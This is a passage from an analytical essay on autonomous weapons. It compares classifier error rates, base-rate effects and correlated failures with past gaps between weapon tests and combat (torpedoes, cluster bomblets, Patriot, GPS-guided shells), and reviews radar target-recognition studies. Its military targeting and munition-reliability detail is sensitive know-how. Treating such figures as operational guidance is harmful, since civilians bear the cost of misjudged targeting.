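The Pentagon's inquiry began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but its findings had not been released when the September reports appeared. Those reports rely on unnamed officials, and as of 20 September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. If the reports are accurate, the weapons hit the chosen place and the mistake was about what that place was, which no kill probability or effect radius could have revealed.

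These accounts establish much less about opaque classifiers. None describes software classifying the school as a military building, and none gives an error rate for Maven. Erfan blames AI in the headline, but the post also lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. The same outdated entry in a fully explainable database could have led to the same attack.

A person who approves the target may also miss such a mistake if they see only the old entry. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

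### The same classifier on two roads

With an ordinary missile, people determine P(L), the first term of the chain, as well as they can before launch. A drone that searches for its own targets determines part of it in flight, so test figures for its classifier become relevant. Trumbull's hypothetical drone, which recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for them, shows why those figures are still not sufficient.

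If there are V armoured vehicles and B buses in the area, and the drones attack everything that the classifier labels an armoured vehicle, the share of attacks that hit the wrong kind of target is:

wrong share = 0.10B / (0.99V + 0.10B)

| In the area | Armoured vehicles attacked | Buses attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 armoured vehicles, 10 buses | 9.9 | 1 | 9 per cent |
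| 10 armoured vehicles, 100 buses | 9.9 | 10 | 50 per cent |
| 1 armoured vehicle, 100 buses | 0.99 | 10 | 91 per cent |

The classifier is the same in every row, so the results differ because the mix of vehicles does. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The calculation assumes that the drones examine each vehicle once and that there is no other traffic. A single drone that attacks the first vehicle it flags does hardly any better, with about a 90 per cent chance of choosing a bus in the last case.

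A weapon can also become less discriminating in use as a campaign succeeds, because fewer real targets remain. Suppose an army starts in the middle row and destroys nine of the ten armoured vehicles, along with ten buses. On the next round of flights, with one armoured vehicle and 90 buses left, 90 per cent of the attacks will be on buses. The test figures have not changed, but a staff that still relied on the first week's results would badly underestimate the share of wrong attacks in the second.

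Raising the detection rate would barely reduce this problem. Even if the classifier recognised every armoured vehicle, 91 per cent of attacks in the bottom row would still be wrong. To bring the share of wrong attacks back to 9 per cent, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate on buses from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The classifier would then have to get through about 3,000 different buses without a mistake for testers to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher.

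The base-rate problem does not depend on the classifier being opaque. A drone with hand-written rules and the same detection and false-alarm rates would attack the same number of buses, and an engineer's explanation of each mistake would not change the ratio of buses to tanks. The commander lacks a traffic count, which reconnaissance can provide. The base-rate problem is therefore a strong objection to giving commanders only a detection rate, but a weaker one to letting them use a classifier they do not understand.

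### Weapons that already choose by signature

Defenders of classifiers can reply that armed forces have long accepted weapons that select their own targets, such as the anti-radiation missiles that Wood cites, which home in on radar signals. Sensor-fuzed munitions search the ground for something that resembles a vehicle. The American CBU-97 bomb, for example, releases 40 small projectiles called Skeets, each with a heat sensor. When a Skeet detects a suitable object, it fires a slug of metal at it. If it finds nothing, it is meant to destroy itself.

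These weapons select targets by a fixed signature, a measurable property that engineers chose in advance. A radar emission or a patch of heat doesn't show which side the radar or vehicle belongs to. In March 2003 an American pilot in Iraq fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar of an American Patriot air-defence battery. The radar was transmitting, so it was the kind of object the missile was designed to find.

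The public record contains little on what users learned about false targets. Open descriptions generally cover what the sensors respond to and how designers tried to keep decoys and clutter from triggering them, but seldom give a false-alarm rate for civilian objects. The chart of kill-probability inputs in Thompson's briefing lists target acquisition and enemy countermeasures among the factors in delivery accuracy, but has no entry for the chance of acquiring a civilian vehicle. On this evidence, nobody can cite these weapons as a precedent for commanders accepting a published rate of mistakes about civilians.

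Users could manage without such a rate by assuming the worst. An officer who knows that a Skeet attacks warm objects the size of a vehicle can assume it will attack every vehicle beneath it with a running engine. Planners then need to know whether any civilian vehicles are in the area, which they can find out because the area is small and the search is short. Each submunition from a modern sensor-fuzed artillery shell searches a circle about 200 m across. Trumbull imagines an autonomous weapon searching 100 square miles, about 8,000 times that area, for 24 hours.

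States have written some acceptance of these weapons into law. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than 4 kg, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The exemption sets no maximum false-alarm rate and does not require the sensor to distinguish a tank from a lorry. The parties evidently did not regard a machine's choice of an individual object as unacceptable in itself, though exempting these weapons from the ban did not mean approving every use of them.

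This history shows that a person has not always picked out the individual vehicle, as the objection claims. It offers less support for relying on a classifier to tell tanks from buses, because users of a heat sensor never expected it to make that distinction. They can also describe in a sentence the heat signature it detects, and look for other things that share it, such as a burning car or a generator. Nobody can confidently describe what a trained classifier detects in this way.

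The precedent fits best where a classifier can only prevent an attack. Suppose engineers add one to a sensor-fuzed munition, so that it attacks a warm object only if the classifier also identifies the object as an armoured vehicle. A staff has already accepted an attack on every warm object in a field with ten tanks and one bus. It would expect the classifier to spare the bus nine times in ten and to make the munition miss one tank in a hundred. Even if the classifier fails completely, the munition attacks only objects it would have attacked without the classifier.

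## How test figures have held up in combat

A weapon's test figures can prove wrong in war because testers did not reproduce how the weapon is actually used, because commanders use it in conditions no test covered, or because the enemy learns to interfere with it. How soon users notice such a failure partly determines how much it weakens the precedent.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

When the US Navy went to war in December 1941, its Mark 14 submarine torpedo had passed long trials at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. Each torpedo came with a log of its test runs, which the torpedo officer used to work out the settings. The logs were wrong, for reasons Rowland and Boyd explain in the chapter "Torpedoes" of the Navy's official history, *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*.

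The torpedo's depth control and the instrument that recorded its depth in trials both worked by sensing water pressure, and engineers had put both where the pressure was misleading. The recorder therefore repeated the torpedo's error, and the log showed no problem. Testers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which gave an independent measurement of depth, but they discounted the nets when these disagreed with the recorder. They also fitted light practice heads so that torpedoes would float for recovery, while the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was making the real warhead heavier. In fleet exercises, crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target ship, and nobody measured how far under they passed.

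After a destroyer exercise off California in 1938, many torpedoes surfaced with mud on their heads, apparently from hitting the bottom in 90 feet (27 m) of water. The Bureau of Ordnance's investigator blamed poor maintenance or rough handling. Tests at Newport in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 torpedo ran four feet too deep, but according to the Naval Submarine League, nobody told the submarine commands.

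Cox (2017) recounts in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that submarines in the Pacific had fired more than 800 torpedoes, with very little success, before an admiral ordered shots into nets that established how deep the torpedoes ran. On 1 August 1942 the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet (3 m) deeper than set. The Bureau did not yet know why, but crews could now allow for the error, and their torpedoes ran at the right depth. The older Mark 10 ran four feet too deep but caused little trouble, because the Bureau had announced the figure within a month or so of Pearl Harbor. As Wood would expect, these crews needed a correct figure more than an explanation.

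Correcting the depth exposed a fault in the exploder, which the Navy had designed to go off when a ship's hull disturbed the Earth's magnetic field. In May 1926 testers had sunk an old submarine with their first shot. They ran no more destructive tests before the war and did most of their other tests at one magnetic latitude. Submarine crews believed that about one torpedo in ten exploded too early, while the Bureau thought it was no more than one in fifty. An early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope, so neither side could prove its figure. Admiral Nimitz had the magnetic feature switched off in June 1943 according to Cox, or in July according to the official history.

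Crews then depended on the exploder's contact mechanism, which also failed. On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* reported 12 hits on a tanker from 15 torpedoes, but only the first two salvoes exploded. Captains aimed for square hits, which jammed the firing pin. Newport's engineers had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but later increases in torpedo speed made the spring too weak again.

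Combat records were no better a guide than the trials. In mid-1943 a report to the Bureau listed nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes, or 0.5 per cent, which *Torpedoes* says was inaccurate. According to Cox, the Mark 14 was very reliable by early 1944, about two years after it entered combat.

Unrepresentative tests weaken the precedent most, because the figures were wrong before anyone used them. A captain who followed the log correctly still missed. The Bureau at first blamed the captains, and the Navy had removed several from command for supposed incompetence or lack of aggression.

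### Testing fuzes by the lot

Testers cannot fire every fuze, because firing destroys it. They fire a sample from each production lot, a batch made under the same conditions, and accept or reject the rest based on the result. Suppose they fire 200 submunitions and reject the lot if more than ten are duds. A lot with a true dud rate of 3 per cent will pass about 96 times in 100, and a lot with a rate of 8 per cent will pass about seven times in 100. The method is good at stopping bad lots at the factory, provided the sample resembles the rest of the lot.

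GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the Army's dud limits for the small bomblets that its shells and rockets scattered in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army generally rejected artillery lots with more than 5 per cent duds. It had waived this limit for only four of 1,649 lots, and the tests implied a dud rate of about 2 to 3 per cent. The Army had a goal of 5 per cent for the M77 bomblets in its rockets, but no firm requirement. The M77's dud rate varied from 2 to 23 per cent between lots, so a full launcher load of 7,728 bomblets would leave between 154 and 1,777 duds.

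Testers had cooled the rockets with the 23 per cent dud rate to −25 °F (−32 °C), and nobody had retested them at Gulf temperatures. Testers had fired the artillery lots only at around room temperature. The Army did not record how many bomblets failed in the war, so nobody can say which test figures held. American submunitions killed at least 25 US service personnel in the Gulf, and the Army attributed 16 of the deaths to improper handling. When the Army developed the rocket, it expected to defend Europe against the Soviet Union, so it gave little thought to its own soldiers crossing ground full of duds.

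An ammunition lot that passes its test can do worse in the field. In storage, metal parts corrode and the explosive parts of the fuze degrade. Rough handling bends or dislodges small components. Mud, snow and vegetation cushion the impact, and the ribbon that steadies a falling bomblet can catch in a tree. The bomblets may not have time to arm if the shell opens too low, which can happen when the crew sets its fuze wrongly or misjudges the height of a hill.

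Some M77 bomblets fail because of their design. Testers who examined unexploded M77s found that in about half, the arming screw had not loosened enough. Another fifth had struck the ground at the wrong angle, since the bomblet needs to land at 65° to 90° to the surface. GAO reports that engineers suspected wind and uneven ground, which armies cannot avoid in combat.

### The M85 in Iraq and Lebanon

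Israel developed the M85 bomblet to solve this problem. If the fuze does not work on impact, a slow-burning delay should set off the bomblet a few seconds later. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74 per cent of their M85s would fail. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared test results with the duds that clearance teams found in southern Lebanon after Israel used the bomblet there in 2006.

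| Where the bomblets fell | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range, lower charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92 per cent |
| Norwegian test range, higher charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47 per cent |
| Lebanon, east of Aytarun | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6 per cent |
| Lebanon, south-east of Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5 per cent |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2 per cent |

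At the Norwegian range, sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion. In Lebanon, a clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 cm of soil and worked out the number of shells from empty casings, base parts and craters. Each shell held 49 bomblets.

The Lebanese figures are rougher, and the researchers listed only sites where somebody had reported duds, which favours a high rate. But that cannot account for most of the gap. At the average Norwegian rate of 1.11 per cent, four shells would leave about two duds, and 19 duds would take about 35 shells. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel had also made an older M85 without the self-destruct feature, but King and colleagues photographed the bomblets to tell the two types apart. They also left out shells that had not opened properly. The rate for the whole Bafliyah site would have been 25 per cent if they had counted those shells.

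The tests provided little evidence about the backup delay. The Norwegian range is flat, hard gravel, on which the main fuze nearly always works, so only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets depended on the delay, and nine of those failed. The delay would matter far more on soft ground. If one main fuze in five failed there and the delay still failed a quarter of the time, the dud rate would be about 6 per cent.

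In Lebanon the bomblets fell mostly on hard soil and rock, so soft ground is not the main explanation for the duds there. Israel had guns that could fire with a larger charge than the Norwegians used. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, which damages bomblets as they leave it. But that kind of damage usually stops a bomblet from arming, and about half the duds in Lebanon were fully armed, compared with nine of the 104 in Norway. Roughly 5 per cent of all the bomblets in Lebanon therefore armed and then failed, compared with 0.1 per cent in the tests. The main fuze and the delay share one detonator, so a bad detonator disables both. The Israeli bomblets were also six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, although King and colleagues doubted that this made much difference. They listed at least 20 ways the fuze could fail before arming, but could not fully account for the failure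 rate in Lebanon.

The first hints came from Iraq in 2003, where a bomb-disposal specialist typically saw two or three duds for each British shell. Detailed counts followed in 2007. British tests in 2005 had given a dud rate of 2.3 per cent, which the Ministry of Defence averaged with the older figure of 0.74 per cent to reach 1.9 per cent.

The difference affects proportionality, because people will be picking olives in the fields where the duds lie. A commander who fires 100 of these shells and expects 0.74 per cent of the bomblets to fail has to allow for about 36 duds. If 10 per cent fail, there will be 490.

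The dispute recurred in 2023, when the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine and said that no more than 2.35 per cent of the bomblets would fail. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, by Norwegian People's Aid, estimated the failure rate for one type of shell, the M864, at 20 per cent or more. The organisation, which supports the ban on cluster munitions, based its estimate on clearance work outside Ukraine.

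### Missiles outside their tested conditions

Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) covers almost 600 missiles that American pilots fired over South-East Asia between June 1965 and September 1968. These missiles, mainly the radar-guided Sparrow and the heat-seeking Sidewinder, achieved about one kill for every ten firing attempts. During the review, the Navy fired another 12 Sparrows, none of which destroyed a target. The review team compared these results with what the services had "expected or desired", a looser standard than the M85's test rates. Several evaluations since 1965 had already made many of the same recommendations, but the results had not improved enough.

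Much of the trouble began before launch. *Against the MiGs in Vietnam* describes how American fighters could detect an enemy aircraft on radar at 30 to 35 miles (about 50 km) but gave up that advantage to identify it by eye, a precaution against shooting the wrong aircraft. By the time the crew recognised the other aircraft, they were sometimes in a close turning fight and outside the range and angle limits for launching the missile, which was not built for those conditions.

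The Navy's air-dropped torpedo, the Mark 13, had a similar problem. Pilots had orders to drop it low and slow to avoid damaging it, which made them easy targets. Tests after the Battle of Midway showed that such drops made the torpedo hit the water at a flat angle and caused more damage. After engineers added rings to the tail and slowed the torpedo's fall, pilots could release it from as high as 800 feet (240 m), according to Cox.

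In the 1991 Gulf War the US Army used Patriot missiles against Iraqi Scuds, and even the combat success rate was in doubt. The Army first claimed success in about 80 per cent of engagements over Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent over Israel, then reduced these figures to 70 and 40 per cent. In 1992 congressional auditors found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. The true rate could have been higher, because many of the other engagements left too little evidence to decide. Some independent analysts who studied video of the engagements thought the true rate was close to zero. A Patriot exploding near a Scud looked like a success from the ground, much as a premature torpedo explosion did through a periscope. Many Scuds also broke up as they fell, so the Patriot had to pick out the warhead among tumbling debris.

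A timing error fully explains one Patriot failure. The system's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a stored value for one tenth, which was too small by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the calculated time was off by a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 m. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours. It searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud and did not fire. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers.

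The designers had expected crews to move the system often and run it for only a few hours at a time. Israeli users noticed the drift after eight hours of continuous running and reported it two weeks before the attack. The Army then warned its units about "very long" running times without saying how long. Restarting the computer would have removed the error, so a crew given a limit in hours could have prevented it without understanding the arithmetic. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

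Failures outside the tested conditions weaken the precedent less than a bad test does, because a commander can in principle compare the conditions of use with those of the test. To do that at Dhahran, someone would have had to realise that running time was one of the conditions to compare.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Excalibur is a 155 mm shell that steers itself to a set of coordinates using GPS satellite signals. In tests it typically landed within a few metres of the aimpoint, at ranges where an ordinary howitzer shell might miss by 100 m. The signals are weak by the time they reach the shell, so a transmitter on the ground can jam them. The shell must then rely on its internal motion sensors, whose errors grow during the flight.

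The Defense Science Board's *Integrated Fire Support in the Battlespace* (2004), by a panel of Pentagon advisers, had already called for better protection against jamming in guided shells, including Excalibur. Daniel Patt, an American defence analyst, later told Congress that about 70 per cent of Excaliburs hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Press reports in 2024 of confidential Ukrainian assessments also put the hit rate below 10 per cent. Neither account explains how hits were counted, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both indicate that the hit rate collapsed.

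The tests had been right about accuracy without jamming, and for a few weeks the figure was a fair guide. It then went out of date because Russia had a reason to jam the signal and did so. Engineers who knew how GPS worked could foresee the weakness, but not when Russia would exploit it or how well. An ordinary shell is less vulnerable to interference because an enemy cannot change the air density or gravity that a firing table depends on.

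Ukrainian crews noticed the change quickly because they could often see where the shells fell, and they could go back to ordinary shells or other weapons. An army firing at unobserved targets might use up its stock before learning that the figure had changed. Jamming also affects every guided shell in the area at once, so firing again does little to make up for a miss. When an enemy adapts, commanders can rely on a test figure only while someone keeps checking it.

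### Figures that held

Historians write more about weapons that failed than about those that worked as promised, so these cases do not show how often test figures mislead. The JDAM, a guidance kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, did about as well in its first war as in its tests. American testers dropped more than 450 of them in 1998 and 1999 and reported reliability above 95 per cent. In 1999 B-2 bombers dropped more than 600 over Yugoslavia, with a reported reliability of 96 per cent. The trials resembled the missions in that aircraft released the bombs from a height onto fixed coordinates, without effective jamming.

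Accurate weapons can still hit the wrong target, as in the reports on the Minab school. Markham and Schmitt (2013) write in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* that American aircraft twice attacked Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan by mistake, though the missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them.

Figures can also be too pessimistic. The Defense Science Board used the official US effectiveness model to estimate how many unguided shells it would take to destroy one lorry parked somewhere in an area of 300 by 100 m. The model gave 868 shells if the crew had only a rough location, 520 if they knew the location exactly and 45 if an observer corrected their aim. The Board considered the model "quite conservative", meaning that real shells would do better. Army and Marine artillery units likewise judged their own unguided fire in Iraq in 2003 to be quite effective,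 though they often had poor assessments of the damage.

A staff that underestimates how effective its shells are will fire more of them than it needs, which makes destroying the target more certain but puts people living nearby at greater risk.

### Finding faults and repairing them

Engineers could explain how all these weapons worked, but that did not prevent the failures. The Navy's designers understood pressure, springs and friction, and Patriot's programmers could read every line of their code. Their mistake was not testing the weapons the way users would use them. In most of these cases, testers missed the fault, and users or clearance teams later found it, or at least the first convincing evidence of it.

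Secrecy delayed the discovery of faults in the Navy's magnetic exploder. The Navy hid the device from its own fleet until the summer of 1941 and issued a dummy version in its place, so the people who would depend on it had no chance to criticise it. When a physicist investigated premature explosions at Newport in 1939, he found four causes in about a week. He also reported that the station's engineers were not testing the exploder properly, but the steps that followed were not enough.

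Once people knew that a weapon was failing, understanding its mechanism helped greatly in fixing it. After the *Tinosa* brought back its last torpedo, the submarine base at Pearl Harbor fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates. The staff saw that the firing pin was jamming and made a lighter one. The Bureau combined it with a stronger spring, and the duds largely stopped. Patriot's programmers corrected the clock within days of the Israeli report, but delivering the fix took longer.

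Knowing the cause did not always lead to a repair. Engineers found that the M77's arming screw turned the wrong way for the spin of the rocket, and the Army estimated that reversing it would lower the dud rate by 2.5 percentage points on average. By the time the new screw was ready, the factory had almost finished making the rockets, so fewer than 1 per cent of them would contain it. The Army thought it too expensive to change the rest.

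In 1943 Admiral Blandy, the head of the Bureau of Ordnance, ordered the Navy not to adopt any torpedo device until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle. States can apply the same rule to an opaque classifier, because the rule requires realistic tests but no explanation of how the device works. If the classifier fails those tests, though, its engineers may not be able to trace the failure to one part and replace it, as the submariners did with the firing pin.

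## How a classifier's errors vary and repeat

A gunner can look up the correction for a headwind, but an officer using a classifier may get only one detection rate and one false-alarm rate for all weather and terrain. Testers could make a similar table for the classifier, with separate error rates for woods and towns, or for steep and shallow viewing angles. The table would help only if the classifier's errors vary regularly with conditions, as a shell's do.

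A small change in wind or muzzle velocity has a small effect on a shell's range, so ballisticians can leave wide gaps between their test shots. A classifier that examines a picture of 128 by 128 pixels starts from 16,384 numbers. Its scores for "tank" and "lorry" change gradually if the pixels do, but its answer switches as soon as one score overtakes the other. When a lorry drives off a road into a wood, thousands of pixels change at once. Testers have no scale on which to interpolate between a road and a wood, and the same is true of a coat of paint, an open hatch or a pile of scrap beside the vehicle. The feature that changes the classifier's answer may also be one that testers never listed.

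### Standard and extended operating conditions

Researchers in automatic target recognition test classifiers under standard and extended operating conditions. Standard conditions closely resemble those in which the training pictures were taken, while extended conditions differ from them in some stated way, such as the viewing angle.

Extended conditions were central to MSTAR, an American military research programme of the 1990s that tried to recognise vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. This kind of radar combines the echoes it receives along an aircraft's path into a picture, and it works at night and through cloud. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) described what the programme's software would have to cope with, including different radar angles, turned turrets, changes of equipment, objects hiding part of the vehicle, and differences between vehicles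 of the same type.

The programme planned for its software to predict from a model of the target how a vehicle should look in conditions nobody had recorded, rather than to collect a picture of every case. Ballisticians similarly calculate shots nobody has fired. Keydel and colleagues warned that software relying on stored examples could handle only the circumstances those examples covered. Trained networks, which learn from examples, later came to dominate the field.

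Researchers went on using MSTAR's pictures for decades. The public set shows ten types of military vehicle, mostly on the same stretch of grass. The 2025 paper *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* describes the usual tests. The radar points 17° below the horizontal for the training pictures and 15° below for the standard test. Extended tests use views from 30° or 45°, other versions of a vehicle, or added noise. Networks have scored about 99 per cent on the standard test for several years, so it no longer separates good classifiers from bad ones.

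### Right answers without the vehicle

A network can get much of that score without seeing a vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every MSTAR picture, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the frames alone. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that all the pictures of one type of vehicle often came from the same background. Networks trained on real data can therefore behave much like the classifier that recognises tanks by their mud, a problem radar researchers have known about since 2004.

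*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) tried to remove the cause by varying the strength of the vehicles' echoes relative to the ground's, so that this ratio no longer indicated a vehicle's type. The networks then relied less on the background, but large ones still learned it.

Shaya's result shows that the background alone can be enough to identify the vehicle, but not that a network uses it when the vehicle is also visible. Belloni and colleagues tested this more directly in an earlier experiment, which Shaya cites. When they removed the background from the pictures they showed to an already trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent. Part of that fall may have come from the unfamiliar blank areas.

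A newer set of pictures has the same weakness. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a drone to record 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. With the vehicles blanked out, Shaya's network still named 63 per cent of them correctly, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. A network that Shaya trained only on the sandstone and bare soil pictures was right on 97 per cent of new pictures from those two scenes, but on 23 per cent of pictures from the other three.

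Removing most of the background from both the training and test images raised the second figure to 31 per cent. The background had caused some of the network's errors, but it explains only part of the fall. Liu and colleagues note that buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes to it. Shaya's cut-outs also included some ground, because a typical vehicle filled only about a third of the square around it.

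A commander could not have found this weakness in the usual test figure. Shaya compared the network with SARATR-X, which had learned from about 180,000 radar images before it was trained on vehicles. Both scored 99 per cent on the standard MSTAR test and 91 per cent on the newer one. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X scored four to six percentage points higher, so it could get more information from the background. In new scenes it scored 17 per cent, against the other network's 23. But Liu and colleagues had found the opposite order, so greater use of the background does not reliably predict which network will do worse.

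### A table for one classifier

Liu and colleagues also produced the closest equivalent to a firing table for a classifier by testing ten networks while changing one condition at a time. These are the results for ConvNeXt, a network developed for ordinary photographs.

| What changed | Training pictures | Test pictures | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Random 70 per cent | Remaining 30 per cent | 96 per cent |
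| Radar frequency | X band | Ku band | 88 per cent |
| Angle below the horizontal | 15° | 30° | 63 per cent |
| | | 45° | 45 per cent |
| | | 60° | 21 per cent |
| Direction of view around the vehicle | 0–60° | 60–120° | 26 per cent |
| | | 120–180° | 14 per cent |
| | | 180–240° | 20 per cent |
| | | 240–300° | 11 per cent |
| | | 300–360° | 37 per cent |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City | 18 per cent |
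| | | Factory | 14 per cent |
| | | Woodland | 4 per cent |

The first row overstates the classifier's performance. Shaya warns that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

The table is better evidence of which changes make the networks less accurate than of how often a weapon would attack the wrong thing. The networks had to name one of 40 vehicles, not just tell tanks from buses, so confusing two similar vans counted as a mistake, though it wouldn't matter to a commander looking for tanks.

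Accuracy falls steadily as the radar's downward angle gets steeper, but not as the view moves around the vehicle, perhaps because a vehicle's left and right sides look alike, as do its front and back to some extent. At 120–180°, ConvNeXt scored 14 per cent and another network, ViT, scored 26. Each classifier therefore needs its own table, and a retrained one may need a new table.

The best classifier for one row can be a poor choice for another. HDANet, which learns to pick out the vehicle's outline as well as its type, scored 89 per cent in the standard test, seven points below ConvNeXt. In new scenes it scored 34 per cent, twice ConvNeXt's score. A buyer who compared only the standard scores would choose ConvNeXt, the worse of the two for an army that expects to fight somewhere new.

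Gunners can add the corrections for wind and muzzle velocity, but a classifier's losses in accuracy can't be combined this way. ConvNeXt lost 33 percentage points of accuracy when the angle changed from 15° to 30° and nearly 80 when the scenes were new, so adding the losses would put its accuracy below zero. Multiplying the fractions of accuracy that remain after each change gives an estimate of about 11 per cent. Liu and colleagues changed one condition at a time, so it is not possible to tell from their results whether this estimate is close.

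Testing every combination instead would take an unmanageable number of pictures. On the sandstone, Liu and colleagues recorded 40 vehicle types at four angles below the horizontal and from 12 directions, in two radar bands, with four ways of orienting the radio waves. That is 15,360 combinations, and the data set has one picture for each, which isn't enough to measure how often the classifier errs on that combination. With a hundred pictures of each, testers could measure a 5 per cent error rate to within about four percentage points, but they would need more than 1.5 million pictures for this one kind of ground.

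Even that table would not cover rain or crowded car parks. Most of the flights took place between eight in the evening and two in the morning, in light wind and dry weather, and Liu and colleagues kept the vehicles apart. Collecting the pictures still took eight people six months, and labelling and checking them took another 16 people about four months.

Developers can make such gaps worse by adjusting a weapon until it does well in the one region where they can test it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that its performance may then fall elsewhere, even in landscapes its training pictures covered. They give the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but checked only in temperate Europe, and do not report a test of this risk.

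### What the viewing angle can predict

The viewing angle is the most promising part of the table, because it is a number available from the radar. Shaya trained networks on pictures from one angle and tested them at others, with 230 pictures of each vehicle type every time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Where the training and test angles are the same, the networks were tested on new pictures from that angle.

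| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88 | 55 | 41 | 22 |
| 30° | 59 | 88 | 71 | 30 |
| 45° | 47 | 72 | 89 | 42 |
| 60° | 30 | 39 | 50 | 83 |

Testers could have predicted the first network's result at 45° without measuring it, by averaging its results at 30° and 60°. The average is 39 per cent, and the measured figure was 41. The same method can estimate six of the entries for untrained angles, with errors of 1 to 12 percentage points. These estimates are crude by a gunner's standards but good enough to warn an officer against a steep approach.

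Accuracy depends on more than the size of the gap in angle. Going from 30° to 45° leaves 71 per cent of answers correct, while the equal step from 45° to 60° leaves only 42 per cent. Shaya suggests that shadows and the radar's distortion of tall objects change fastest at steep angles, but has not tested this.

Training at more angles did not help when the total number of pictures stayed the same. When tested at 45°, a network trained at 30° scored 71.0 per cent, and one trained at both 30° and 60° scored 71.3 per cent. More pictures at every angle might have changed the result.

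Adding training pictures of some vehicles can make a classifier worse at recognising others. An army might have pictures of its enemy's vehicles from every angle but pictures of other vehicles from only a few. Shaya simulated this by training a network on pictures of 30 types at both 15° and 60°, and of another ten at 15° only. At 60°, the network recognised the 30 types 69 per cent of the time but the ten only 9 per cent of the time. It would have recognised the ten 22 per cent of the time if it had been trained on no 60° pictures at all.

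The network seems to have learned that a steep view meant one of the 30 types. It gave nearly 90 per cent of the pictures of the other ten a name from that group, and it had no option to answer "unknown". Testers who used only the 30 types would have reported 69 per cent and missed the problem. If a weapon's developers have steep views of tanks but none of buses, the classifier may mistake a bus seen from above for a tank.

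Shaya proposes a rule that requires good records of the training pictures but no understanding of the network. For each type of vehicle that might be in the picture, the system compares the current viewing angle with the nearest angle in the training pictures. If the gap is large, it passes the picture to an analyst. A drone without a radio link could break off its attack instead. The rule cannot help with a vehicle that is missing from the training pictures, and there is no equivalent number for how much a farmyard differs from a sandstone plain as a background.

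### Deliberate deception

An enemy can also try to make the classifier fail. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists electronic jamming and adversarial perturbations (changes to the input designed to cause wrong answers) among the things a system must withstand. The error rate then depends on what the enemy knows and does, as it did for the Excalibur shells in Ukraine. Testers can have a team try to deceive the classifier and report how often the team succeeds, but a cleverer or better-informed enemy may succeed more often. A method that works against one copy of the classifier may also work against the other copies.

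### Twenty munitions and one fault

Suppose an army sends 20 munitions into an area, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the object it finds. If the errors are independent, the army should expect one mistake on average, and 20 mistakes are all but impossible. If instead the errors all come from a shared fault that appears in 5 per cent of attacks and makes every munition misjudge its object, the average is still one mistake per attack, but 95 per cent of attacks produce no mistakes and 5 per cent produce 20.

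| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no mistakes | 36 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Chance of all 20 | About 1 in 10²⁶ | 5 per cent |

Copies of a classifier are likely to fall between these extremes, because they see different objects from different angles. If 4 per cent of areas have churned ground, where each munition has an 80 per cent chance of error, and the chance elsewhere is just under 2 per cent, the overall rate is again 5 per cent. The chance of ten or more errors in one attack is then about 4 per cent, compared with one in 90 million if the errors were independent.

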